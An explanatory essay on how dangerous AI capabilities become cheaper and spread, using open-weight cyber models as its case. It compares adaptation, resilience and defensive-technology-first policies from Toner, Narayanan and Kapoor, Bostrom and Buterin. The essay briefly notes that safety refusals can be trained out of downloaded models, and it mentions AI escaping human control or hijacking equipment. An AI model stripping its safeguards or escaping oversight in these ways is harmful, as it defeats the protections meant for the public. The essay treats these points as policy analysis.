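# The race between falling costs of dangerous AI and the deployment of defenses

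## Why dangerous capabilities get cheaper, and what it means to be in time

A dangerous AI capability is an ability that would let a model's user do serious harm, such as breaking into computer networks or making a pathogen. These abilities usually appear first in one of the most expensive models and later in cheaper ones. For example, on 7 April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find unknown flaws in software and build working attacks on them with almost no human steering. Anthropic offered it only to eleven partner organizations and more than 40 others that build or maintain critical software, and warned that similar skills would soon spread (*Project Glasswing*, 2026). On 14 August the Chinese company Z.ai announced GLM-5.3. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.ai held back the files that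 make up the model for two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards. By the end of August anyone could download them. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues tested GLM-5.3 for Anthropic and found that it could also build complete attacks unaided (*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, 2026).

The two releases came less than five months apart. Some policy researchers want society to adapt during an interval like this one. Others want to build protective technology well before the interval begins, or to lengthen it by restricting the computing power available for AI. All of them need to explain why the capability becomes cheap and how much has to happen before it does.

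### What an AI model costs

Developers build a model by adjusting billions of numbers, its parameters or weights, until it performs well on a vast body of text and on practice tasks. Engineers measure the computing power this takes, called compute, in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single additions or multiplications of numbers with a decimal point. Training is a large one-off expense. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) cites a figure of at least $4.6 million for the rented computing used to train GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI introduced in 2020.

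Running a finished model costs far less than training it, but the cost recurs with each use. Anthropic priced Mythos Preview at $25 per million input tokens (fragments of words) and $125 per million output tokens, so a job that reads ten million tokens and writes one million would cost $375. Creating a capability requires enough money to train the model, but using one that already exists requires only enough to run it.

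The cost of training an AI model to a given level of performance falls for two main reasons. First, chips improve, so a dollar buys more operations. Pilz and colleagues report that the chips used for AI doubled in performance per dollar about every two years between 2006 and 2021. Second, better methods raise algorithmic efficiency, the amount of AI performance that a given amount of compute yields. In image recognition, researchers halved the compute needed to reach 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, every nine months between 2012 and 2022.

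These two trends multiply. A doubling every two years is a factor of about 1.4 a year, and a halving every nine months is a factor of about 2.5, so together they cut the cost about 3.6-fold a year. This agrees reasonably well with the prices Pilz and colleagues quote for training such a classifier, which fell from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021, a 200-fold fall in four years, or roughly 3.8-fold a year. Image classifiers are tiny by current standards, though, so the rate for today's language models would have to be measured separately.

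Distillation also lowers costs. A developer asks a stronger model many questions and trains a cheaper model on the answers, which gives the cheaper model some of the benefits of research that someone else paid for. Even if it doesn't want to, a company that sells access to a strong model is therefore also selling training material to its imitators.

A developer can also add a capability to a model it already owns. Z.ai made GLM-5.3 from the same base model as GLM-5.2 and changed only the post-training, the later stage of training. According to the GLM-5 team's model card, *GLM-5.3* (2026), the new version completed 130 of 869 tasks in a test of building working exploits (attacks that use a software flaw), while the old one completed 39. Each task had a six-hour limit. The team wrote that this skill "developed faster than we expected".

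### The frontier and a fixed capability

The frontier means the most capable AI systems that exist at a given time, so a model at the frontier in spring may trail it by autumn. A fixed capability is a set level of ability, such as finding and exploiting flaws in a browser unaided, that does not change as the frontier advances. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the policy researcher Helen Toner uses this distinction to argue against long-term access controls. Her starting point is that each new frontier model tends to cost more than the last, while the price of matching any one level of performance drops quickly once somebody has reached it.

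A government can feasibly track frontier AI development. Training a frontier model takes a cluster that may hold hundreds of thousands of advanced chips, and few companies can pay for one. Officials can find clusters of that size and question their owners.

Following a fixed capability is much harder. Suppose that training a model able to help a novice attack a power grid takes 10²⁶ operations today, and that a law requires a license for every training run of that size. If better algorithms keep halving the requirement every nine months, after three years the same ability will take about 6 × 10²⁴ operations, a sixteenth of the threshold, and developers will be able to train such a model without a license. Legislators could keep lowering the threshold, but each cut would cover more developers, most of them training harmless models. Toner compares this to an imaginary nuclear technology that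 needs less and less uranium for a weapon, until inspectors have to monitor anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

The danger of criminals or terrorists misusing AI depends mostly on what their AI can do, not on how it compares with the best models. Someone who can break into a hospital's network can do so whether or not a company has a far better model.

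### The access effect and the performance effect

Pilz and colleagues put the spread of old capabilities and the advance of the frontier into one model. Write *i* for the dollars an actor spends on training, *f*ₕ for the function that turns dollars into operations, and *f*ₐ for the function that turns operations into performance. Performance is then

*p* = *f*ₐ(*f*ₕ(*i*)).

Better chips raise *f*ₕ and better algorithms raise *f*ₐ, so the curve of performance against spending shifts over time. A given level of performance gets cheaper, so more actors can afford it, which they call the access effect. A given budget also buys more performance, for the richest developer as much as for anyone else, which they call the performance effect.

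In their illustration, a large investor is the first to reach some dangerous capability X. Later the access effect brings X within reach of a smaller company, but by then the performance effect has carried the large investor on to a more dangerous capability, Y. Falling costs therefore spread X without eliminating the leader's advantage, and the leader may be able to use that advantage for defense, for instance by finding software flaws before weaker models can exploit them. The authors warn that this may not work in biotechnology, where attack may be so much easier than defense that even a superior model would not make up the difference.

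The model assumes for simplicity that everyone gets the efficiency gains at the same time and that each actor's spending stays constant. Neither assumption describes the industry well. Large developers have raised their spending faster than others and keep some of their methods secret, which widens their lead. The lead narrows on tasks where performance has a ceiling. Classifiers of handwritten digits, for example, passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, and further improvement now has almost no value. Some harmful tasks may have ceilings too, since improving a model that can already break into a given system adds little.

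Heim and Pilz's *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities* uses "performance" to mean a direct technical measure, such as the error rate on test data, which improves smoothly. Capabilities, meaning the real tasks a model can do, may emerge abruptly, so smooth performance gains give poor warning of them. Warning can also be limited because some dangerous capabilities don't start out expensive. The paper mentions specialized models that predict how viral proteins interact with a host, which could help someone develop a biological weapon and may never have needed much compute.

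### A formula for the waiting time

The access effect translates into a waiting time with a little algebra. Let *C*₀ be the cost of training a model with the dangerous capability when it first appears, and let the cost fall by a factor of *r* every year. After *t* years it is *C*₀/*r*ᵗ. An actor with a budget of *b* can afford the training once that amount has fallen to *b*, which gives

*t* = ln(*C*₀/*b*) / ln *r*.

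If a capability costs $1 billion at first, its cost must fall 10,000-fold before a small actor (an individual, criminal group or small organization) with $100,000 can afford it. That takes about 8.4 years if the cost falls threefold a year, or 4 years if it falls tenfold a year. Both rates are illustrative, as are this budget and the others below.

| Budget of the actor | Years until affordable, *r* = 3 | Years until affordable, *r* = 10 |
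|---|---|---|
| $100 million | 2.1 | 1 |
| $1 million | 6.3 | 3 |
| $100,000 | 8.4 | 4 |

The estimated time depends on the logarithms of the budget and the first cost, so even a large error in either has a modest effect. Misjudging the small actor's budget by a factor of ten changes the estimate by about two years at the slower rate and one year at the faster. The rate matters more and is harder to know in advance.

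The formula treats money as the only obstacle, but Pilz and colleagues point out that large training runs are also difficult to engineer and need talented researchers and sufficient data. For a small actor who has to train the model from scratch, *t* is therefore likely to be too short an estimate. Distilling or stealing a finished model would make it too long.

### Being in time

Two more quantities are needed to test a policy against a waiting time. The deployment lag is the time from deciding on a defense until it protects most of those at risk. The adaptation buffer, Toner's term, is the time from seeing that a dangerous capability is coming until it is widely available. Heim and Pilz's similar "critical period" starts when a large investor develops the capability. Toner's buffer can start earlier if someone forecasts the capability, for example from trials that measure uplift. Uplift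 is how much AI improves a person's chance of completing a harmful task compared with other tools, such as a search engine.

A defense arrives in time if its deployment lag is no longer than the adaptation buffer plus any earlier preparation:

deployment lag ≤ adaptation buffer + earlier preparation.

If the buffer for some capability is 18 months and the defense takes 30 months to put in place, defenders have to begin at least a year before anyone sees the capability coming. Delay after the warning uses up the buffer, so a government that spends six of the 18 months deciding what to do has 12 left to act.

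The right-hand side adds up to the time between the decision to build a defense and the spread of the danger. Its two parts are still worth separating, because defenders know what they are preparing for only during the buffer. Earlier preparation has to go into measures that make sense without that knowledge, such as faster software updates or better ventilation, and someone must pay for them while the threat is still speculative.

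GLM-5.3 became available less than five months after Anthropic's announcement. Many of the partners had already used Mythos Preview for several weeks before the announcement, but organizations outside the program could start only in April. If a defense takes those organizations a year to install, they would have had to begin by the previous summer to have it ready in time.

"Most of those at risk" is a loose standard. Firefox has about 200 million users, and a fix that reaches 90% of them meets that standard but leaves about 20 million people exposed.

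### Why a published model skips the curve

The formula describes an actor who trains a model. It doesn't apply to a small actor who uses an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. The developer has already paid for the training, so the small actor pays only to run the model.

GLM-5.3 has 753 billion parameters. At one byte each they fill about 750 gigabytes, too much for an ordinary home computer, so most users have to rent a server or pay a company that hosts the model, but the expense is still small. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) reports that in controlled tests for the research group Epoch AI, the model carried out a serious attack on Firefox with about $1,000 of compute, a hundredth of the small actor's budget in the example above.

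When a developer publishes its models, a small actor's wait depends on the developer's budget instead of its own. If a company with $100 million releases whatever it trains, everyone waits 1 to 2.1 years, as in the first row of the table, instead of 4 to 8.4. In 2026 the wait was shorter still, at least for skill of roughly the same kind. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* places GLM-5.3 where the closed frontier stood six to seven months earlier, which suggests that GLM-5.3 was somewhat weaker than Mythos Preview.

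The end of the buffer also becomes harder to forecast. Researchers can measure the trend in falling costs, but a release depends on a decision inside one company and cannot be undone. A developer that sells access to a model on its own servers can monitor how customers use it and cut them off. Once Z.ai had published the weights, it could do neither to people running their own copies.

A small actor can do less with free model weights than a large one can. Heim and Pilz note that large investors can run more copies of a model and run them faster. The small actor gets the model's full capability but can afford only a limited number of attempts. At $1,000 per attempt, for example, $100,000 buys about 100.

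## The case for adapting before a capability spreads

Once anyone can download a capable model, neither its developer nor a government can easily control who uses it, but defenses can still reduce the damage those users do. Software companies can fix flaws, hospitals can install backup power, and health agencies can stockpile masks. Policy researchers call such measures adaptation, and several argue that it should be the main response to the misuse of AI.

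### Why Toner rejects permanent restriction

Toner starts from an argument common among people who work on AI safety. AI is getting better at coding and scientific research, which could make it much easier to hack critical infrastructure or release a new pathogen. Enough people want to do such things that some will try. Existing defenses cannot reliably stop them, and a single success could kill thousands or millions. Many who accept this conclude that governments must keep dangerous models out of almost everyone's hands indefinitely. Toner thinks the premises are "basically right" but the conclusion is probably wrong.

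That conclusion is a form of nonproliferation, a term from nuclear arms control for stopping a weapon from spreading. She was answering Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who had proposed tracking advanced chips, guarding model weights and building safeguards into models. She is open to each measure in a supporting role, but she objects to relying on them for more than a couple of years, because the cost of a given capability keeps falling and the number of people to watch keeps growing.

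In Helen Toner's uranium comparison, inspections become more invasive and less effective. Real nuclear controls avoid both problems because a bomb needs a scarce material that few people want for anything else, and highly specialized plants to enrich it, as she explained in a 2025 interview on the podcast *The Cognitive Revolution*. AI has no equivalent. She estimates that often only a couple of years pass between when a task needs a world-class computing cluster and when a laptop with a good gaming chip can do it.

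Some supporters of open-weight models stop at the argument that a ban would fail. Toner goes further, because showing that a ban would fail doesn't prevent the attacks. She proposes using the adaptation buffer to make society harder to hurt, and describes two ways to lengthen the buffer.

Toner wants to preserve the limited delay before a capability becomes widely available. Companies already keep their newest models private, and openly available equivalents follow months or years later. Better forecasting would also let the buffer for adapting begin sooner. OpenAI wrote in its documentation for Deep Research, an AI research tool, that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. Toner treated this as a clear enough forecast and argued in 2025 that the buffer for that capability had already begun.

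Defenders can gain six months to prepare by delaying a capability's spread or by forecasting it. Delay withholds a useful tool from legitimate users, and one developer who refuses to take part can end it. Forecasting takes nothing away from users, but the forecast may be wrong, and it gains time only if somebody acts on it.

For cybersecurity, Toner suggests a large program to train infrastructure operators, incentives to build the best models' abilities into widely used defensive software, and plans for recovering from a major attack. For biological threats, she lists vaccines and antivirals that work against many pathogens, stockpiles of protective equipment, better disease monitoring, and screening of synthetic DNA orders. She says she is an expert in neither field and offers the lists as a sketch. Many useful measures have no connection with AI, such as the FBI's ability to detect plots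 early, which she mentioned in the interview.

She limits the argument to misuse. She expects adaptation to work less well if AI systems themselves escape human control, because people have long experience with dangerous tools but none with machines more capable than they are. Export controls on chips cannot stop someone from running eight processors in a basement, but they can reduce the number of organizations able to build the largest clusters.

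### Where defenders can interrupt an attack

Toner's examples range from vaccine research to crisis planning. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, offer a way to sort such measures by the point at which they act. They divide the path to harm into five steps:

1. A developer creates a capability.
2. The capability spreads to various users.
3. Someone uses it in a way that could cause harm.
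4. The use causes an initial harm, such as a break-in.
5. The initial harm leads to wider damage.

Measures aimed at the first two steps change which capabilities exist and who has them. Adaptation takes both as given and acts on the other three steps. Avoidance makes harmful use harder or less attractive, defense makes it less likely to succeed, and remedy limits the damage after it succeeds. Climate policy is similarly divided between cutting emissions and preparing for a warmer climate.

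One of the paper's examples is a terrorist group that uses a future AI system to attack critical infrastructure. Such a group may be more willing to attack than a state, because it is less accountable and has less reason to fear retaliation. State-level attackers have already caused this kind of harm without AI, by shutting down electrical grids in Ukrainian cities.

Governments can discourage the attempt by agreeing to track and prosecute cyberterrorists across borders and by getting better at finding intruders inside infrastructure networks before they act. If the group attacks anyway, operators can reduce its chances of success by using AI to find and patch flaws and by warning one another of attacks in progress. If the grid still goes down, backup power keeps hospitals open, engineers who have rehearsed a restart restore power sooner, and compensation spreads the cost.

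Simple arithmetic shows why measures at different steps work well together. The expected yearly damage is roughly

number of attempts × chance that an attempt succeeds × damage per success.

Suppose attackers make 20 attempts a year, 10% succeed, and each success causes $500 million in damage. The expected damage is $1 billion a year. If avoidance halves the number of attempts, defense halves the success rate, and remedy halves the damage from each success, the expected damage falls to $125 million a year, even though none of the three measures is close to perfect.

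The figures are invented, and the calculation assumes that the measures don't fail together, though in practice they might. An electricity company with too few staff to install patches probably also has too few to rehearse a restart. The result is also less reassuring for an engineered pandemic, where one successful attack could kill millions of people and an eighth of the expected damage would still be enormous.

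To keep such measures up to date, a society has to repeatedly assess risks, choose responses, put them in place and check whether they work. Bernardi and colleagues define resilience as the capacity to do this. As an example of early action on a forecast, they cite the US research agencies DARPA and ARPA-H, which invested in hardening infrastructure before AI tools for finding software flaws had become widespread.

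### Resilience without a forecast

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor support many of the same measures, although they start from a calmer view of AI, set out in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). They expect AI to transform the economy over decades, as electricity did, because organizations have to change how they work before they benefit. Electricity hardly showed up in productivity statistics for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station. The gains came after factory owners had redesigned their buildings around production lines.

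Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a model often cannot distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. The same persuasive email could be marketing or phishing, an attempt to trick someone into giving up a password. They therefore want the main defenses against misuse to be where attacks arrive, such as email filters, browsers, operating systems and staff training. Engineers have spent decades improving these against human attackers.

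They define resilience as acting before harm occurs to reduce the damage. Most of the policies they list would be useful however AI develops. These include early warning systems, legal protection for safety researchers and more technical expertise in government. Policies that encourage open model releases are riskier. Open releases would spread power and access more widely but could make a superintelligent system harder to control, so they advise governments to proceed cautiously and be ready to change course.

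They also consider nonproliferation brittle. If society's main protection is that attackers lack access to a model, a single theft of its weights could remove that protection. Concentrating the market in a few models creates a similar weakness, because a flaw in one would affect every product built on it. Computer worms spread widely in the 2000s because so many machines ran Microsoft Windows.

The journalist Derek Thompson accepted much of Kapoor and Narayanan's economic argument but thought AI's unpredictable dangers justified extraordinary government action. In a reply published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan named three features that make an intervention extraordinary: it restricts people before there is evidence of harm, burdens companies that did not cause the harm, and bypasses ordinary lawmaking, for instance by emergency order. They think a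 measure with more of these features needs a stronger justification.

Kapoor and Narayanan's main precedent is encryption. The US government restricted exports of encryption software because it feared that criminals would use it, then dropped most of the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and commerce. The analogy is loose because encryption mainly protects the person who uses it, while a model that finds software flaws can help an attacker as readily as a defender. They also mention an opposing precedent, in which Americans accepted an expansion of FBI surveillance after terrorists had started using dynamite.

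By November 2026, arguments for resilience no longer included much doubt about AI's progress. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and highly capable models to remain widely available. They still think that human and organizational change will determine how quickly AI affects society. They call resilience the most neglected part of the response to AI risk and have founded a research organization, STABL, to work on it and other questions.

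The policy doesn't depend on seeing AI as normal. *AI is not normal technology*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that gradual effects don't make AI a normal technology. It still accepts that the policy conclusions may be correct, since defenders must not slow down while attackers speed up.

### How fast harm arrives

Slow adoption delays AI's benefits but may not delay its harms. In The Cognitive Revolution interview, Toner compared a disaffected teenager in a basement with the thousands of companies that run critical infrastructure in the United States. The teenager can use a new model soon after its release, while the companies have to work through old code and complicated divisions between office computers and the systems that control machinery. She therefore expects a "dangerous transition period" even if AI favors defenders in the long run.

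Narayanan and Kapoor were less worried in 2025. They argued that automated tools for finding flaws tend to help defenders, who can test their own systems and fix what they find. In a slide deck also called *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan wrote of society's preparation for catastrophic risks that "we have work to do but we're on track".

Kapoor and Narayanan's 2026 essay is closer to Toner's view. They point out that attackers don't have to wait for organizations to adopt AI, and they don't expect a smooth transition by default. They recall that when the internet was new, 15-year-olds brought down leading shopping sites and search engines before defenses caught up. They think schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies are most at risk this time, and they consider Anthropic's early access program for defenders important but insufficient.

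They disagree more about biological weapons. Toner regards AI that helps novices make pathogens as a new danger for which the adaptation buffer has already begun. Narayanan and Kapoor consider bioterrorism no more an AI risk than an internet risk, because the same controls on materials and equipment work in either case. An attacker also needs laboratory skill that is hard to learn from text. Both views support stronger controls on materials, so the disagreement is mostly about urgency.

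Toner's plan works best when someone sees a particular capability coming. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, a companion to the 2025 essay, instead warns policymakers against "the false comfort of prediction" and recommends building the ability to react to impacts nobody foresaw. This general preparation can help against surprises, but it has no deadline, so governments find it easy to postpone.

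### When adaptation takes longer than the buffer

The history of electricity is also evidence against the adaptation strategy. If organizations need years to reorganize around a useful technology, hospitals and water companies may need years to adopt defensive tools too. GLM-5.3 followed Mythos Preview in much less time, and Kapoor and Narayanan themselves think that nonproliferation can delay the spread of a capability by a few months at most.

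Toner's answer is to make defenses easier to adopt. She puts less weight on what the most advanced model can do for security than on whether a water treatment plant operator who knows little about AI can use a finished product. Easier adoption could shorten the deployment lag considerably. But according to *Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026), operators of critical infrastructure in the United States are already adopting AI faster than they can guard against its risks. Defensive AI tools installed in a hurry could add to those risks.

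Deploying a defense sooner reduces risk even if the capability has already spread. For example, if a defense takes 30 months to deploy and the capability spreads after six, people are exposed for 24 months. With an illustrative 5% annual chance of a catastrophic attack, the total risk over that period is about 9.8%. Finishing six months sooner reduces it to about 7.4%.

Several threats may also arrive together. An agency that could prepare for AI-assisted hacking in two years may not manage it while also preparing for engineered pathogens, especially during an economic or international crisis. General measures ease this problem, since backup power helps a hospital whether a hacker or a storm caused the outage. Measures specific to one threat don't ease it, because vaccine factories and software updates need different experts, and training more of either takes time.

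Even with enough time, institutions may fail to act. Bernardi and colleagues note that societies took decades to introduce measures against smoking after its dangers were widely understood. Toner agreed with her interviewer, Nathan Labenz, that the poor response to the lessons of the last pandemic was a bad sign. Kapoor and Narayanan blame the many points at which someone can block a decision in the US government. Resilience requires legislation, funding and cooperation among many agencies, whereas the president can restrict a few AI companies by executive action. Restrictions are therefore politically easier, even for people who think they would work less well.

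Toner replies that adaptation can at least begin in many places at once. State and local governments, companies and individuals can all improve their defenses without waiting for an international agreement. This is a good reason to expect some progress, but it may be uneven and leave the weakest organizations exposed.

A buffer can also disappear. Toner raises the possibility that a new technique could suddenly make models that people have already downloaded much better at hacking. Z.ai's unexpectedly fast gains from post-training alone make this plausible. If someone else had found such a method for a released open-weight model, defenders would have had only the protections they had already built.

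Toner concedes that adaptation may fail. If AI advances so fast that several new threats, economic disruption, international turmoil and a possible loss of control over AI all come within a few years, she writes, "I don't particularly like our chances". She argues that using the available time well is a better plan than trying to restrict access forever, but she accepts temporary restrictions. Many people who call for nonproliferation tell her, when pressed, that they want open releases delayed by a year or two so that defenders can prepare, which she considers close to her own position. An extra year would have more than tripled the time between the announcement of Mythos Preview and the release of GLM-5.3.

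## The case for developing defensive technologies first

An adaptation buffer of a few months may be enough time to install an existing defense, but it is hardly enough to invent one. Some researchers therefore want governments and philanthropists to fund protective technologies years before the threats they address appear, and to slow the dangerous technologies where they can. They call this differential technology development.

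### Bostrom's principle and its later form

In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that a feasible technology with large commercial potential probably cannot be stopped, at least while many states act independently and the technology needs neither rare materials nor large factories. An imperfect ban may be good enough for chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, but it is useless against a machine that copies itself in the wild, because a single breach could be fatal. Governments can still influence how fast technologies arrive and in what order, so Bostrom proposed slowing the dangerous ones and speeding up the beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the hazards of other technologies.

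His main worry was nanotechnology. He wanted defenses against tiny self-copying machines in place before many independent powers could build them. He also considered a harder case, in which the machines are much easier to build than to defend against and the designs are already on the internet. In that case he saw no option except to stop the technology from spreading until countermeasures were ready, if necessary by using force against a state that refused to cooperate. His principle has therefore always included restricting technology, but only until the defenses are in place.

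*Differential technology development* (Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues, 2022) turned the idea into advice for research funders and regulators. Its precedent was climate policy, where governments promoted low-emission technologies to reduce the damage done by fossil fuels. Sandbrink and colleagues described four kinds of technology when they announced this version, and they renamed the approach in a peer-reviewed version, *Risk-sensitive innovation* (2024). Most of the examples below come from a separate book chapter, also titled *Differential Technology Development*, by Anders Sandberg, one of the team.

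| Kind of technology | What it does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Risk-increasing | Causes gradual harm or could cause a catastrophe | Research that makes pathogens more transmissible |
| Safety | Modifies the risky technology itself | Code locks on nuclear weapons |
| Defensive | Reduces the risk without modifying the risky technology | Seat belts, vaccines |
| Substitute | Gives similar benefits at less risk | Solar power in place of coal |

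The difference between safety and defensive technologies matters for AI because an attacker may control the model. Training a model to refuse harmful requests is a safety technology, but someone with an open-weight model can train the refusals away. A patched browser is a defensive technology, and it protects its user whatever model the attacker has.

Safety technologies can fail even in the hands of their owners. The United States began fitting code locks to its nuclear weapons in the 1960s, but Sandberg notes that the military resented them, fell years behind in using them, and may have set the codes to all zeros.

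### How the order of arrival changes the risk

Sandberg discusses Bostrom's conjecture that, unless research effectively stops, people will eventually obtain every important capability that technology allows. If this is even roughly true, banning a dangerous technology only delays it, and the order in which technologies arrive is one of the few things people can still choose.

His survey of past bans supports the same conclusion. Bans tend to work when the technology needs large, expensive and visible infrastructure, when few people want it, or when a single authority decides on the ban and enforces it. Restrictions on human reproductive cloning held because demand was very low. Decades of global effort have not stopped the production of recreational drugs, which people want and can make in small, hidden places. Frontier AI training still needs visible infrastructure, but reaching any given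 level of capability stops requiring it as costs fall.

Quantum computing shows how the order in which two technologies arrive can matter. Sandberg expects fully developed quantum computers to break nearly all current encryption. Quantum-safe encryption is designed to withstand them and can run on ordinary computers, so it can come first. Suppose quantum computers arrive in year 10 and everyone finishes changing their encryption in year 13. For three years, anyone with a quantum computer can read other people's secrets. If everyone finishes in year 9 instead, the world ends up with the same two technologies without those three years of exposure.

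If *a* is the year in which the attack becomes possible and *d* the year in which the defense is in place, the exposed period is

max(0, *d* − *a*).

As long as the defense arrives after the attack (*d* is later than *a*), finishing the defense a year sooner helps exactly as much as delaying the attack by a year. Once the defense arrives first, finishing it even sooner only adds a margin in case the forecast is wrong.

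Defenses for encryption are needed even earlier, because a spy can copy encrypted messages now and read them once the machine exists. For a secret that must last *s* years, the defense is in time only if *d* + *s* ≤ *a*. If medical records must stay private for five years, hospitals in the example have to finish deploying the defense by year 5.

Sandberg also imagines a history in which vaccines came before long sea voyages, which he thinks would have prevented the pandemics that Europeans carried to the Americas. That may be too hopeful, because somebody would still have had to bring the vaccines to the people at risk.

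### Why speeding up may be easier than slowing down

The Manhattan and Apollo projects probably brought the atomic bomb and the moon landing forward by a decade or more. Sandberg considers them poor models, because each used a noticeable share of a superpower's budget during an arms race. He prefers the example of solar power, where the price of modules has fallen by about 20% with every doubling of the total number shipped, so ten doublings cut it to about a tenth (0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.11). Early buyers pay more, but their purchases lower the price for later buyers. A similar curve could apply to air filters or protective masks, though probably not to training the staff of a water company.

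Having many independent decision makers also favors accelerating defenses. Suppose 20 well-meaning laboratories could develop a harmful technology, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly judging it beneficial. The chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. Philosophers call this the unilateralist's curse. The same effect helps protective technology. If 20 funders each have a 90% chance of wrongly rejecting a good project, there is the same 88% chance that at least one pays for it.

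The calculation assumes that funders judge independently, but those who share advisers will tend to make the same mistakes. One willing funder is enough to develop a defensive technology, but thousands of hospitals, companies and households then have to decide for themselves whether to use it.

### Buterin's defensive accelerationism

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the blockchain platform Ethereum, has built a political outlook on the same principle. His essay *My techno-optimism* (2023) argues that technology has done enormous good and that even a decade of delay does great harm, but that the pursuit of profit alone will not lead to the right technologies. He called his position d/acc, in response to effective accelerationism (e/acc), a movement whose supporters want faster technological progress in general. The "acc" stands for acceleration, and the "d" for defensive, decentralized, democratic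 or differential.

Buterin divides defense into four areas. In the physical world, he cares more about resilient infrastructure than missile shields, since he expects most deaths in a nuclear war to come from broken supply chains. In biology, he wants air quality, testing and vaccines good enough to stop outbreaks without compulsion. Cyber defense covers attacks where reasonable people agree who the attacker is. His examples include hardened operating systems and cryptographic proofs that let people prove their citizenship without revealing who they are. Information defense covers disputes where people don't agree who the attacker is, such as arguments over misinformation. For these he favors prediction markets and Community Notes, which lets users of the social network X add context to posts.

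He wants these defenses to work without a central authority, partly because of Switzerland's example. Its cantons hold much of the power and its voters settle major questions by referendum, and he thinks mountains helped such a loose state survive among stronger neighbors. Where attack is easy, he expects people to accept a strong protector, who may then stay in charge permanently. He also thinks communities are bad at punishing wrongdoers without a central board or a mob. Better defenses reduce the need for punishment. If vaccines arrive quickly, for instance, nobody needs to hunt for people who spread the disease.

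Buterin's other reason is that central authorities may themselves cause the danger. In his follow-up essay, *d/acc* (2025), he points out that governments funded risky virus research and that the World Health Organization took years to acknowledge that Covid spreads through the air. He thinks that militaries are the most likely source of an AI catastrophe and that governments would by default exempt them from safety rules.

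The objection Buterin found most compelling came from people working on AI safety. They argued that if AI matches humans in three years and far surpasses them three years later, there is no time to build all these defenses, so governments must also slow the dangerous work. His first answer is to make users of AI legally liable for the damage they cause, along with the companies that develop the models or offer them as a service. He also suggests holding the owners of equipment liable if an AI takes it over and uses it to cause a catastrophe, which would give everyone with a network a reason to secure it.

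If liability proved too weak, he would want the ability to cut the world's available compute by 90–99% for one or two years at a critical moment. The limit would apply equally to all countries and cover industrial chips but not home computers. He calls both liability and the compute cut "only temporary stopgaps", because he expects whatever a supercomputer can do today to be possible on a laptop in five years. Toner often estimates a couple of years for that change, which would make the defenses even more urgent.

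Buterin's fallback fits awkwardly with the rest of his outlook because its more advanced version would centralize a good deal of authority: the chips would stop unless three major international bodies approved their use each week. Buterin responds that approval would apply to every chip or none, so no government could quietly exempt its friends. *Thinking Out Loud*, a post on the Summer of Protocols forum, describes a tension here that grows with the scale of the risk. It quotes Sandbrink's team, who concluded that delay is difficult unless one actor or a few coordinating actors lead a technology, and that international organizations may have the most leverage.

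### Who pays for defenses in late 2026

The largest sum is a $25 billion pledge by the OpenAI Foundation for AI resilience and curing diseases, according to the Institute for Progress, an American think tank. Some of that money could go to curing ordinary diseases, which would not protect anyone from misused AI, so $25 billion is the most the pledge could provide for defenses.

The Institute for Progress, a think tank, looks for projects worth funding. Its collection *The Launch Sequence* contains essays that each propose a specific AI project in science or security. The premise is that companies lack sufficient incentives to deal with some of the risks that AI creates. In January 2026 the institute opened a rolling call for more ideas. Applicants send a pitch of 200 to 400 words, and *Request for Proposals, The Launch Sequence* lists an honorarium of $10,000. The staff help the chosen applicants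 write a plan, meet philanthropic funders and recruit a leader. Building the defenses described in the published essays depends on outside funding.

Smaller programs give grants directly. The Foresight Institute, a nonprofit, offers money, office space and compute to open AI projects for science and safety, with hubs in San Francisco and Berlin and a new one in Cape Town. Applications to its *AI for Science & Safety Nodes* call closed on 31 October 2026. The listings site fundsforNGOs puts the program's budget at about $3 million a year, in grants of $10,000 to $100,000. OpenAI is giving $1 million, plus up to $1 million in credits for using its models, to projects on economic opportunity and social resilience under its *new policy ideas for the intelligence age*. More than 400 people and organizations responded. The winners are to produce research, policy models and some working prototypes.

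Some AI safety funding does not pay for defenses. The AI Safety Fund gets its money from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several philanthropies. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* describes the fund's aims as responsible development and independent testing of frontier models. In Sandbrink's terms, this work is mostly safety technology, which does little to protect against a criminal using a downloaded model.

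Some funders paid for physical equipment before the recent surge of money. Balvi, a fund described in Buterin's 2023 essay, began with an accidental cryptocurrency windfall in 2021. It has paid for air filtering and air-quality monitoring in India, Sri Lanka, the United States and elsewhere, as well as work on vaccines and cheap tests, and it requires the results to be open source. Sandberg cites a public program, Safe Genes, through which the US military research agency DARPA has sought ways to control and reverse gene editing.

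### Tools that serve both sides

Many technologies, such as tools for finding software flaws, help both attackers and defenders. Bostrom regarded a development that helps both equally as neutral for security, unless responsible countries gain it first. The forum post *beyond defensive technology* adds that a technology can also be disruptive, overturning the existing balance in a way that may favor either the established power or the challenger.

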